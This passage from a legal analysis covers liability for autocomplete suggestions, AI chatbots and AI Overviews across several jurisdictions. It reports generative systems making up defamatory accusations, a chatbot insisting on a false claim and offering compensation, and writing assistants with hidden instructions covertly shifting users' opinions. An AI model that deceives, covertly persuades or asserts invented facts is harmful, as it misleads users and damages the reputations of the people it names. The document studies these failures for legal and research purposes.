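On 14 May 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the BGH, overturned that decision. Its ruling, *Google "Autocomplete"* (2013), is based on what users expect. Google designs its suggestions to be useful so that they attract users, who in turn attract advertisers. The software offers the combinations people have typed most often because these tend to reflect a real connection. Someone who sees "fraud" after a name will therefore suppose there is a reason for it. The judges concluded that the suggestions claimed "a factual link" between R.S. and the two words, as Jordans (2013) translates it in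 *German court orders changes to Google search hints*. They accepted that an ordinary reader may not have a precise crime in mind, but thought "fraud" suggests at least cheating somebody.

"A factual link" is a vague accusation, because R.S. might have been a victim of fraud or an expert on it. But few people about to do business with him would have read the suggestion so charitably.

The BGH then held that the suggestions were Google's "own" content, because Google's program had analysed the searches, joined the words together and offered them to new users. Google therefore could not rely on the exemptions in German law for companies that merely transmit or store other people's information.

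This did not make Google liable for every harmful suggestion. Developing the software was a lawful business activity, and a defamatory combination appears only if users search in a certain way. Google could be blamed at most for failing to take precautions. Checking every suggestion in advance would make the service impossible or unreasonably difficult to run. A filter might work for child pornography, but no filter can recognise every false accusation. The BGH therefore held that Google generally has to check a suggestion only once it knows of a violation. If the person affected points one out, Google must prevent such violations in future. The judges sent the case back to Cologne to decide whether Google had broken this duty and whether it owed R.S. any money.

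### Why responsibility begins with notice

The BGH separated attribution from liability, much as UNCITRAL later did for contracts. It treated the words as Google's from the moment they appeared, but held that Google had no duty to remove them until it knew about them.

Notice matters partly because it makes prevention feasible, since an employee can review a single reported suggestion but not millions of them. A company that ignores a complaint can also begin to look as if it has adopted the statement as its own. Tamiz v. Google, a 2013 English case, concerned comments on a blog that Google hosted. The Court of Appeal thought that a company that leaves defamatory material up after a complaint might have made itself responsible for it (Karapapa and Borghi, 2015, *Search engine liability for autocomplete suggestions*).

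This arrangement has a drawback for R.S., who has to discover the suggestion before he can complain. A client who saw it and went elsewhere is unlikely to have told him why, so he will probably have to bear that loss himself.

It is also awkward for Google, which has to decide whether R.S. is a fraudster. A court in the Swiss canton of Jura refused in 2011 to impose such a duty, because a search company cannot verify complaints and would risk liability whenever it ignored one. The safest course for Google is to remove whatever people complain about, which helps real swindlers as well as honest traders. But removing a suggestion does much less damage than removing an article, because the web pages remain and anyone who already suspects R.S. can still type "fraud" themselves. For suggestions, at least, it seems fair to hold Google responsible only after it has been notified.

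In the European Union, people may be able to have a suggestion removed without showing that it is false. In Google Spain, a 2014 case about search results, the EU's Court of Justice held that a search company controls the personal data it processes and may have to remove links to outdated or irrelevant information about someone. Karapapa and Borghi argue that the same reasoning covers suggestions, so many private individuals could have them removed without proving harm. Politicians and other public figures would find this harder, because the public has more interest in knowing about them.

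### Hong Kong, France and elsewhere

Albert Yeung, who founded a Hong Kong entertainment business, sued Google because its autocomplete suggested the names of triad gangs and serious crimes when users typed his name. Google is an American company, so he needed the court's permission to serve the papers abroad, which required him to show a good arguable case. In August 2014 Justice Marlene Ng held that he had one, but she did not decide that Google was liable.

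Google argued that it was a passive facilitator whose algorithm needed no human input. It also warned that policing suggestions could compromise the "entire basis of the internet", according to Lau's *Hong Kong tycoon can sue Google over 'autocomplete' search suggestions, court rules*. Ng doubted that the software was neutral because, as Cheung's *Defaming by Suggestion* describes, the program recombined and transformed what users had typed, and Google had made 516 improvements to its search service in one year and edited some results by hand. She thought the more fundamental question was whether people remain responsible for "acts done by his/her tool", and within what limits.

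Under Hong Kong's common law, anyone who intentionally helps to convey defamatory words to another person is a publisher, even if they do not know the words are defamatory. A main publisher, such as a newspaper, cannot use ignorance as a defence. A subordinate publisher, such as a newsagent, can plead innocent dissemination until it knows, or ought to know, about the libel. Ng did not decide which kind Google was. Cheung thinks neither description fits, because treating Google as a newspaper would force it to abandon autocomplete, while treating it as a newsagent would understate how much its software contributes. She prefers a duty to remove suggestions after a substantive complaint, which is close to the German rule.

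France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, reached the opposite conclusion. One claimant had received a three-year sentence for corrupting a minor, and Google's suggestions added "rape" and "Satanist" to his name. In February 2013 the court accepted that the words were defamatory if taken literally, but held that judges had to consider the suggestions' function, which was to help people find web pages. In June, five weeks after the German judgment, it rejected a company's complaint about the suggestion "escroc" (swindler), holding that words displayed automatically in a search box have no meaning of their own.

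Italian courts have disagreed. A court in Pinerolo compared a suggestion to a question, and thought that a man whose name appeared with "under arrest" had suffered no harm because the search results made clear that he wasn't. That reasoning works only for people who read the results. In May 2013 the Court of Milan found that "sect" beside a foundation's name was defamatory because it plainly meant that the foundation was a sect, but that the same word beside a man's name suggested nothing so definite. This is a fine distinction, but it at least considers what a reader would understand. The French court's approach doesn't, even though a suggestion that serves a function can still mislead.

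In 2018 the High Court of Australia allowed Milorad Trkulja to continue a defamation claim that concerned autocomplete predictions as well as search results. The court later held in Google v. Defteros that Google was not the publisher of a defamatory newspaper article linked from its search results. Chambers' *High Court rules Google is not a publisher in defamation case* quotes two judges as saying that the link "merely facilitated access" to the article. That reasoning is hard to apply to autocomplete, because suggesting "fraud" after a person's name can harm that person before anyone follows a link.

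### "Other people typed it"

Google's best defence is that it only passes on what its users type. Suppose thousands of people did search for "R.S. fraud". Some had heard a rumour, some were wondering whether to buy his supplements, and a few may have been competitors trying to plant the phrase. Their searches show that people were curious about R.S. and fraud, but they are poor evidence that he cheated anyone.

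Users can't see any of this from the suggestion. A list headed "Other people have searched for" would come closer to a report of users' behaviour. In October 2013 a Paris court criticised Google for describing searches as "related", because this encouraged people to think that the words had something to do with the person. Even an accurate heading might not protect a search company from liability. In common law countries, a newspaper that prints a false rumour generally can't defend itself by proving that the rumour was going round.

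Suggestions also change what people search for. Suppose 50 people a month search for "R.S. fraud" unprompted. Google then starts suggesting "fraud" to the 10,000 people a month who type his name, and 2 per cent of them click on it out of curiosity. The suggestion now causes 200 of the 250 monthly searches. Unless Google excludes those clicks, its count mostly reflects the effect of its own suggestion. The Paris court that criticised the word "related" had already described this snowball effect in 2010, in a decision that an appeal court reversed.

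Claimants often point out that Google already filters its suggestions. It has excluded words such as "torrent" under pressure from the entertainment industry. This shows that Google can remove a suggestion, but not that it endorses the rest. The defence that others typed the words is therefore a good reason not to hold Google liable before it knows of a problem, but a weak reason for leaving the words up after R.S. has shown that they are false.

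### Section 230

In the United States, R.S. would face a larger obstacle. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that came from another "information content provider". That term covers anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. Google would therefore lose this protection if it helped develop the accusation.

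US courts have had to decide how much a website can help shape what its users say before it loses the protection of section 230. The leading case is Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com, which a federal appeals court decided in 2008. The website required people looking for a room to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and it used the answers to decide which listings they saw. Housing groups said this was illegal discrimination. The judges held that section 230 did not protect the compulsory questions or the filtering, because the website had *materially contributed* to the alleged discrimination. They held that section 230 did protect an open box in which users could write whatever they liked.

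The judges contrasted the site's questions with *neutral tools*. If someone types "white roommate" into an ordinary search engine, the engine has not contributed to any discrimination, because it would handle any other words the same way. The judges also said that a website that corrects the spelling in a user's message keeps its protection, but one that deletes "not" from "he did not steal the artwork" has created the libel itself.

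Applied to suggestions, these tests depend on what the software did with people's searches:

- If thousands of users typed exactly "R.S. fraud" and Google ranked it by popularity, the damaging word came from them and the ranking treated it like any other. A court would probably call this a neutral tool.
- If users typed "R.S. cleared of fraud" and the software shortened it to "R.S. fraud", Google has in effect deleted the "not".
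- If nobody typed the phrase and a model composed it, it is hard to name the other person who provided it.

Google's responsibility is debatable even when it suggests a popular phrase. When someone types only "R.S.", Google introduces the subject of fraud. Cheung cites the legal writer Michael Smith, who argues that Google materially contributes only until the user completes the search. It is also odd to say that users "provided" the phrase. In Batzel v. Smith (2003), the same appeals court held that section 230 covers material only if the service could reasonably think that the sender meant it to be published online. People who type into a search box are usually looking for information, and many would be embarrassed to see their searches published.

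Guy Hingston, a doctor, sued Google in California because it completed "Guy Hin" with "Guy Hingston Bankrupt", but he dropped the case before the court ruled.

Google can also invoke the constitutional right to free speech. A 2012 paper that it commissioned argued that search results express editorial judgement, like a newspaper's choice of stories, and some US courts have accepted this argument for rankings. It is hard to reconcile with a section 230 defence, because Google would be claiming the suggestions as its own opinion while attributing them to its users. Google could answer that it selects the suggestions but its users supply the words, as with a newspaper's letters page, though a newspaper can be liable for the letters it prints.

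The biggest difference from German law is that notice hardly matters. In Zeran v. America Online (1997), another federal appeals court held that a service keeps its protection even after someone complains. It reasoned, much like the Jura court, that services would otherwise remove anything anybody objected to. If section 230 covers the suggestion about R.S., Google may lawfully keep showing it even if he sends proof that it is false.

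### Whether accepting a suggestion makes it yours

The argument for holding an email writer responsible for suggested words is simple. Only the writer knows what the message is supposed to say, and the writer can ignore or change the suggestion. So a person who accepts the words and sends them is their author, just as if they had typed every letter.

An author in Hobbes's sense owns the words and answers for them, whether or not he composed them. An author in the everyday sense also thought of what to say. The argument is strong for the first sense, but it supports the second only if people judge suggestions against opinions they already have, and experiments give good reason to doubt that they do.

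In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone, and the others had a GPT-3 assistant that suggested how their text might continue. Hidden instructions made the suggestions favorable to social media for some writers and critical of it for others. Another 500 people then judged the opinion in each sentence.

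Writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media was good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. The writers' opinions also shifted in a survey afterwards, where 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, against 35 per cent of those who had written alone, a small effect of about a fifth of a standard deviation.

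Laziness explains part of the change in what people wrote. The assistant had the most influence on people who finished in under 160 seconds, but it also affected those who took four to six minutes. People wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggestions, and only 11.5 per cent came entirely from the assistant. Few noticed the bias, and even among people who disagreed with the assistant, only 30 per cent said its suggestions were unbalanced.

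One weakness of this experiment is that Jakesch and colleagues asked people about their earlier opinions only after they had finished writing. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Jakesch, avoided this in later work, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first of two experiments, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. On a five-point scale, those whose assistant made suggestions in favour of the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to that position than people who wrote alone. Reading the same arguments as a list had less effect.

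The second experiment had 1,097 participants, who wrote about the death penalty, votes for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had recorded their opinions weeks earlier. The opinions of people who wrote with the assistant again moved towards the view in its suggestions, while those of people who wrote alone did not. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they began and told others immediately afterwards, but neither measure reduced the shift.

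In the first experiment, about 30 per cent of the people with an assistant accepted none of its words, and their opinions shifted too. This is a problem for the view that the important moment is when the writer presses the key to accept a suggestion, because a person can reject every suggestion and still take on the assistant's opinion.

In *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues investigated how this happens. They interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions, and analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. The suggestions often interrupted writers who were still working out what they thought, and the writers turned to deciding whether they agreed with them. One said they would not have thought of "misinformation" or "hate speech" without the suggestions. Another disagreed with the assistant and spent the essay arguing against its points, so the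 essay was still about subjects the assistant had raised. Nearly all the interviewees felt in control because they could change the text later.

Writers are still responsible for what they send. People pick up opinions from newspapers and friends without noticing, and we still hold them responsible for what they say. But the provider may also be responsible. If a company tunes its assistant to praise one political party, it is responsible for secretly trying to influence millions of people, and this need not reduce each person's responsibility for their own messages.

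### "90 days", accepted without looking

The clerk at the shop types "you can return it within", presses the key to accept the suggested text in grey, and sends the email. He never notices that the suggestion says 90 days.

The customer sees an email from the shop, cannot tell which words the clerk typed, and has no reason to care. UETA attributes the email to the shop, just as if the clerk had typed "90" himself. The special rule on input errors does not help the shop, because the clerk made no mistake in dealing with the customer's electronic agent.

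It is less obvious how much to blame the clerk. The experiments are only a rough guide, because they tested opinions rather than facts, and their suggestions were much longer than a number. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of single-word suggestions, notes earlier evidence that longer ones may influence writers more. Unlike the essay writers, the clerk also has a written returns policy he can check.

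But some people do get into the habit of accepting text unread. Two of the people Bhat and colleagues interviewed read the first few suggestions carefully, found them good, and then began to press the key "without reading the entire sentence". A clerk who has accepted 200 sound suggestions in a morning may do the same. That makes his mistake easier to understand but doesn't excuse it, because he knew he was answering a question about a deadline and could have checked the number in a second or two.

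The shop chose the conditions in which he made the mistake. If it expects 60 replies an hour and leaves the suggestions switched on, it can predict that clerks will stop reading them. A line in the staff handbook saying suggestions may be wrong is probably not enough. Williams-Ceci's warnings failed to protect people's opinions. A warning might work better for facts, but the shop has no good reason to rely on it. It would be safer to stop the program from suggesting numbers, or to have it fill in the returns period from a table that somebody has checked.

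The company that made the email program left the decision to the clerk, but it would bear more of the blame if shops had complained for months that the program kept offering "90" and it had done nothing. Likewise, if a clerk reported the problem to the shop's manager on Monday and the manager ignored it, the manager bears most of the blame for Friday's email, even though someone else pressed the key.

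## Generative models: responsibility for sentences the system composes

The clerk could read "90 days" before he sent it. When the shop's chat model answers a customer directly, nobody at the shop can read the answer first, and it may be a sentence that nobody has written before. The people who have gone to court over such sentences either relied on a chatbot's answer or were falsely accused in a model's output.

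### A bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. According to the reply, passengers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the date on their ticket. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the site, which ruled out applications after travel.

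Moffatt bought two one-way tickets and applied for the reduced rate six days later. After months of emails, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still would not pay. Moffatt then went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called that "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. The argument would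 have been bad even if a human agent had given the information.

Rivers treated the claim as one for *negligent misrepresentation*. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care and carelessly gave out false or misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the bereavement fares, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees. (Rivers put the price of the two tickets at C$1,630.36. They add up to C$1,640.36, so Moffatt seems to have lost C$10 to a human adding error.)

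The case may not have involved a generative model, although it is famous as a ruling on AI. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it more than two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chatbot could easily have been a rule-based program with a wrong sentence in its script. On Rivers's reasoning, the information was Air Canada's either way, but the type of program might affect whether the airline was careless. An employee can find a wrong sentence in a script by reading it, whereas a company can test a generative model for weeks without seeing the sentence that later misleads somebody. Rivers did not need to consider what testing would be enough, because Air Canada offered no evidence that it had done any.

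A German appeal court in Hamm has since reached a similar result. The chatbot on a cosmetic clinic's website described its two doctors as specialists in aesthetic medicine, and a consumer group sued. According to *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, the court rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party and held the doctors, who manage the company, responsible whatever data had gone into the chatbot. It allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice because the question was new. DLA Piper thinks the two cases may show courts holding companies "effectively" strictly liable for their own chatbots, meaning liable without proof of carelessness. That fits the results better than it fits Rivers's reasoning, which required carelessness.

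### A promise of 100,000 yuan

In June 2025 a man named Liang asked a general-purpose chat app about applying to a Chinese university. The app gave him inaccurate information about one of its campuses and, when he objected, insisted that the campus existed. It then wrote, as translated in City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000*, "If the generated content is incorrect, I will compensate you 100,000 yuan". After Liang pasted in admissions information from the university's website, the app admitted the mistake and advised him to sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court.

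He did, asking for 9,999 yuan. The court rejected the claim in a judgment that it announced in December 2025, and neither side appealed. A report in the legal newspaper Zhejiang Fazhi Bao, *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), gives four reasons why the promise did not bind the company:

- An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot be the company's agent, representative or messenger.
- The company had not used the model as a tool for setting or conveying its own intentions.
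- Neither common understanding nor business custom gave Liang good reason to rely on a randomly generated promise.
- The company had never indicated that it would be bound by what the model generated.

Liang also claimed compensation for being misled. The court held that he had to prove fault, because a chat app is a service, not a product subject to strict liability. It reasoned that such an app has no single purpose to test it against, that its information is not usually very dangerous, and that the provider cannot foresee or control each answer well enough. It also worried that strict liability would hold back the industry.

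According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), the court then held that a careful provider must screen strictly for illegal content, warn users clearly that answers may be wrong, and use the technical safeguards that are normal in the industry. It does not have to guarantee that every answer is right. This company had displayed warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat, and its software looked up documents before answering, so the court found no fault. Liang had also failed to prove that the answer made him miss a chance to apply anywhere or spend money.

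### Why Air Canada paid and the Hangzhou company did not

Rivers and the Hangzhou court agreed that a chatbot is not a legal person but drew opposite conclusions. Rivers concluded that the chatbot's words were the airline's because they could be nobody else's, while the Hangzhou court concluded that the chatbot could not commit the company. A chatbot's legal status therefore can't explain why the results differed.

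The Hangzhou court's first reason, that a model can't be an agent, is its weakest. A car park's ticket machine can't be an agent either, but its owner is still bound to let the motorist park. A judge of the court, commenting on the case in Zhejiang Fazhi Bao, called current chat models auxiliary tools for writing and looking things up. So the court regarded the model as a tool but declined to treat its output as the company's promise.

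What the two claimants could reasonably believe explains much more. Air Canada had put a chatbot on its own website to answer questions about its fares, and the answer was plausible because an airline might have a 90-day window for refunds. Moffatt relied on that answer when he bought two plane tickets. The Hangzhou app answered questions about anything, and its maker had no special knowledge of the university. Few people would suppose that a company had agreed to pay 100,000 yuan for a wrong answer in an open-ended chat. Liang also already thought the answer was wrong when the promise appeared, and suing was the only thing he did in response to it.

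The two cases would probably have been decided differently if their facts were swapped. If Air Canada's chatbot had offered Moffatt C$20,000 for any mistake, it is hard to imagine Rivers awarding it. If the Hangzhou company had set up its app to answer questions about refunds on its own subscriptions, it would look much more like a company using a tool to convey its intentions. UNCITRAL's article 8 would explain both results more simply than the Hangzhou court's reasoning about legal persons. Under that article, the promise would count as the company's, but Liang could not rely on it because the company could not reasonably have expected it and he should have known that.

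The shop with the 30-day returns policy is in much the same position as Air Canada, except that its customer asked after buying the item. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have travelled at full fare, so the chatbot's answer caused the loss. The shop's customer would have to show that the wrong answer made them miss the returns deadline.

### Google's overview of a Munich publisher

Someone a chatbot has misled at least took part in the conversation. Someone a chatbot has defamed may never have used it.

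In January 2026, Google's autocomplete offered "Betrugsmasche" (scam) to people who typed the name of a Munich publisher's online shop. Anyone who accepted the suggestion saw an *AI Overview*, a summary that a generative model writes above the ordinary search results. One version began "Ja" (yes) and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It connected the publisher with unrelated companies, listed the typical features of the alleged scam, and included advice on how to respond. Its sources included a law firm's warning about another business, and that warning did not mention the publisher.

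The publisher and one of its subsidiaries complained to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not deal with complaints sent to that address and referred the companies to an online form, which they filled in. Eight days after the first complaint, the same search still produced much the same accusations. On 24 February Google asked for more information.

On 28 May, Munich Regional Court I (2026) banned Google from repeating most of the accusations, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Google had argued that it only displays other people's information and so need not act until someone points out an obvious violation. The court held that the overviews were Google's own statements because they answered the question with new wording and headings, gave advice and, above all, contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had introduced the model and offered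 it to the public, and only Google could influence how it worked, so it had to accept the model's output as its own.

Google also argued that the links beside the text would show sensible readers that the summary rested on other people's pages, and that such readers would know not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that the overview did not rest only on those pages, because the connection with the other companies was new. It also said that whoever makes a statement is not normally excused because readers can disprove it by further research. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, because many people read only the front page. An overview is likewise complete in itself, and this one contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The court added that if everyone had to check every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

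That last point is strong, because Google can hardly argue in court that users should have read ten web pages when it tells them that an overview saves them from doing so.

The 2013 German decision on autocomplete also treated the suggestions as Google's own content, but limited Google's duties to violations it knew about. The Munich court thought an overview went further because it answers a question instead of only suggesting one. It also thought people could do without overviews, since ordinary links already make the web usable. The two companies had complained, so the court left open whether Google's duty to check an overview also begins only after a complaint. The practical change is therefore smaller than it first appears. However, the court refused to limit Google's duty to *obvious* violations, since Google can compare an overview with its sources without contacting anyone.

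The court was also worried about people who would otherwise have no remedy. If a website accuses a publisher of fraud, the publisher can sue the website. But if the model generates a false accusation by combining two innocent pages, neither page's author has said anything wrong, so the publisher can seek a remedy only from Google.

*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) calls the falsehood in the case ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. The ruling is interim and awards no compensation. Google announced in June 2026 that it would appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*, Google said the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and not the way overviews display web content in general.

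A Berlin court reached a different result on 1 June. A perfume company objected to overviews that named cheaper "scent twins" of its brands and linked to the sellers. According to SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), the court held that Google was not itself using the trademarks, partly because a link to a search result supported every statement and the text added little to those results. Trademark and defamation law apply different tests, so the decisions don't conflict. Together they suggest that the further an overview departs from its sources, the more likely the company is to be held responsible for it as its own statement.

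### Walters, Wolf River and Starbuck

Three American cases have gone less far towards holding anyone responsible, though two of them are unfinished.

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by a gun-rights group. When he pasted in parts of the complaint, the summary was accurate. When he gave it only a link, ChatGPT replied that it could not open the page, then produced a summary anyway. The summary accused Mark Walters, a radio host who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, of embezzling money from the group. Riehl found out within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false and did not publish it. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. In Walters v. OpenAI (2025), Judge Tracie Cason decided for OpenAI without a trial. She held that the output was not defamatory in the circumstances, that Walters had not shown fault, and that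 he could not recover damages.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that an AI Overview falsely listed it among the companies that the state's attorney general had sued over hidden fees. As in Munich, autocomplete had led people to the false answer by suggesting "lawsuit" after the company's name. Wolf River put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million. Google moved the case to a federal court, but Judge Jeffrey Bryan ruled in January 2026 that it had done so too late (The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, 2026). The dispute therefore goes to a state court, which has yet to decide whether Google is liable.

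Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. In his *Complaint* (2025), he accuses the company of spreading "radioactive lies" about him through its AI products for nearly two years. He says the products called him a child rapist, among other things, and linked him to a white supremacist. Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case on 24 July 2026, in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that she acknowledged the case opened "a new frontier for defamation law" but thought ordinary precedents were enough at this stage. Her ruling means only that Starbuck may try to prove his allegations. He had earlier sued Meta over its chatbot's false claim that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol, and later dropped that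 case.

### Whether anyone would take it as fact

Defamation requires a statement that people could reasonably understand as factual. Cason thought Riehl could not have understood ChatGPT's summary that way. ChatGPT had told him it couldn't open the link, and its information stopped in 2021, well before the lawsuit began. OpenAI's terms and the screen warned of mistakes. Riehl had seen the program invent things before, and he had the real complaint to compare with the summary.

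This is persuasive about Riehl, but it would be much less persuasive about a homeowner who searches for Wolf River before paying for solar panels and reads, falsely, that the attorney general has sued it. She has no complaint to compare the sentence with, and nothing in it suggests that it was made up. A claim that a company has been sued is clearly a statement of fact. Riehl's experience shows that some outputs mislead nobody, but it doesn't show that generated sentences are never statements of fact.

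Google made a related argument in Starbuck's case. According to Particle's *Google Moves to Dismiss Robby Starbuck Defamation Suit Over AI Outputs*, it said that Starbuck had misused developer tools to induce the false statements, had not disclosed his prompts and had not named anyone who believed the results. If only Starbuck saw the statements, they did not damage his reputation. An AI Overview is easier to complain about than a private chat, because anyone who runs the same search may see something similar.

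German law distinguishes claims of fact from opinions, which normally have wide protection as free speech. The Munich court treated the alleged connection with other companies as a claim of fact and "known for dubious business practices" mainly as an opinion. It banned the opinion as well, because that opinion rested on a false claim of fact. It also gave the opinion less weight because an algorithm had produced it and it did not express anyone's conviction. Holding Google responsible for an opinion that nobody held fits the view of assertion as a commitment much better than the view that an assertion expresses a belief.

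The court required Google to show that the damaging factual claims were probably true. Google produced bad customer reviews, but the court would not accept anonymous complaints as proof. The publisher lost on two points. One overview had mentioned that the publisher worked with a certain debt collector. Because there is nothing shameful about that, the publisher had to show that the statement was false, and it failed. The court also refused to ban the claim that the publisher sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way, because neither overview contained that claim and readers might at most have inferred it.

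### Whether the words came from somebody else

In the United States, section 230 covers only information that someone else provided, which clearly includes ordinary search results. In Stearns v. Google (2025), a federal court in California repeated that the law generally protects search engines in how they handle "content created by others". *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, includes the case.

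A company can use section 230 only if another person provided the particular information at issue. Google or OpenAI could argue that generated text also comes from others, because their models are trained on text that other people wrote. But journalists also learned their words and most of their facts from other people, and nobody attributes their articles to those people.

Suppose people search for one of the shop's rivals, and an overview mentions stolen kettles. How well the defence works depends on where the accusation came from.

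- If a customer wrote in a review that the rival sells stolen kettles, and the overview quotes the review, the accusation is the customer's. Section 230 probably applies.
- If the overview puts the review into its own words without making it any worse, the company wrote the sentence but added nothing to what makes it defamatory. A court could go either way.
- If the review said that thieves had stolen the rival's kettles, and the overview turned this into an accusation against the rival, no one else provided the accusation. The model has done what the judges in Roommates.com had in mind when they imagined a website deleting the word "not".

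The false statements about Walters and Wolf River look like the third kind, if the claimants' accounts are right. OpenAI did not rely on section 230 against Walters. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text goes beyond selecting or digesting other people's content and so is not protected. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote section 230, have said much the same. None of this binds a court, but the reasoning is sound for invented accusations.

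The Delaware court that has Starbuck's case applied section 230 in 2025 to protect Apple, Snap and Verizon. *Section 230 Preempts Predator Access Claims Against Apple, Snap, and Verizon*, also on Goldman's blog, quotes the judge as saying that a man unconnected with the companies had created the content "entirely". It would be difficult to say that about a biography of Starbuck that no human wrote.

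The distinction gives companies a slightly odd incentive to keep close to their sources. Under section 230, an overview that copies a malicious review word for word is safer than one that tries to summarise ten reviews fairly and gets one of them wrong. Keeping close to its sources is also how Google won in Berlin.

### What a warning can do

Warnings helped OpenAI and the Hangzhou company, while the Munich court noted that the overview had none. But the warnings helped in different ways, not all of which would work elsewhere, so a line saying "AI can make mistakes" may not be enough.

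A warning can change what a reader takes a sentence to mean. Cason treated OpenAI's warnings as having this effect, alongside everything else Riehl knew. A general warning is weak on its own. If a newspaper printed "some of our stories may be wrong" on every page, readers would still take a story about a mayor's arrest as news. A general warning doesn't identify which sentence to doubt, and generated sentences sound equally confident whether they are true or false.

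A warning can also show that the company took care, which is mainly how the Hangzhou court used the warnings. The court said the notice has to be conspicuous, and that the app should also display a warning when it answers questions where someone's safety or property is at stake. This approach seems right for a general-purpose app whose maker can't check every subject, but not for a shop's answers about its own returns policy.

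Finally, a warning can make it unreasonable to rely on an answer, but only for people who had the chance to read the warning and could act on it. If the shop's chat window had said "please confirm important details with our staff", and the customer could have telephoned in two minutes, the shop would have a fair argument about the 90 days. Air Canada had something weaker, a link to a page with the correct policy, and Rivers did not think the customer should have to work out which part of the website was wrong.

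The publisher in Munich is in a different position, because it never agreed to use Google's model and no warning was addressed to it. A warning helps the publisher only if it stops readers from believing the accusation. If half of them believe it anyway and buy their books elsewhere, the publisher loses those sales even if the warning convinced the other half. So courts should be slower to accept warnings as a defence against claims from people a model has defamed than against claims from people who chose to ask it something.

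### Fault when nobody knew of the sentence

In American defamation law, a private person generally has to show that the publisher was at least negligent. A public figure has to prove *actual malice*, which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it, and has little to do with spite. Nobody at OpenAI knew that the sentence about Walters existed, so nobody there could have known or suspected that it was false.

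Walters argued that OpenAI had released ChatGPT knowing that it sometimes makes things up. Cason answered that this reasoning would make OpenAI liable for every falsehood, however careful it had been. Walters had given no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently, while OpenAI had shown that it worked to reduce errors and warned users that some would remain. She also treated Walters as a public figure and found no actual malice.

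She was right that knowing a system makes mistakes is different from knowing about one of them. Every newspaper editor knows that some of next year's stories will be wrong. But her decision leaves a claimant free to prove negligence with better evidence. An engineer might testify that software can check any accusation against a named person before displaying it, and hold back those that no source supports. The Munich court thought that Google could make this kind of comparison. If such a check is cheap and other companies use it, a company that doesn't begins to look careless, even if nobody there knew about the particular sentence.

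Fault is much easier to prove once somebody has complained, because an employee who reads the complaint knows about the sentence and the company can no longer say that nobody knew. This is why it matters whether Google left false claims about Starbuck in circulation for nearly two years. The same reasoning appeared in the Singapore cryptocurrency case, where the judges would have counted anything the people running the software learned before the trades.

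A complaint about a generative model is harder to act on than one about a web page, though. Google can't just delete the sentence, because the model may produce it again in other words. By the time of the Munich hearing, the overviews had changed, and one expressly told readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious business. The court still found a risk of repetition, because Google had given no binding undertaking and could not rule out that the old accusations would return. So a company that takes a complaint seriously has to test the model with many versions of the question, and repeat the tests after it updates the model.

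Starbuck also tries to prove what Google knew by claiming that it deliberately built a bias against him into its model, which he says he learned from the model itself. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, discusses this as a way to prove actual malice. Adams called the claim "sensational" but would not disregard it before the parties had exchanged evidence, because it was not yet clear whether such a system can examine its own programming.

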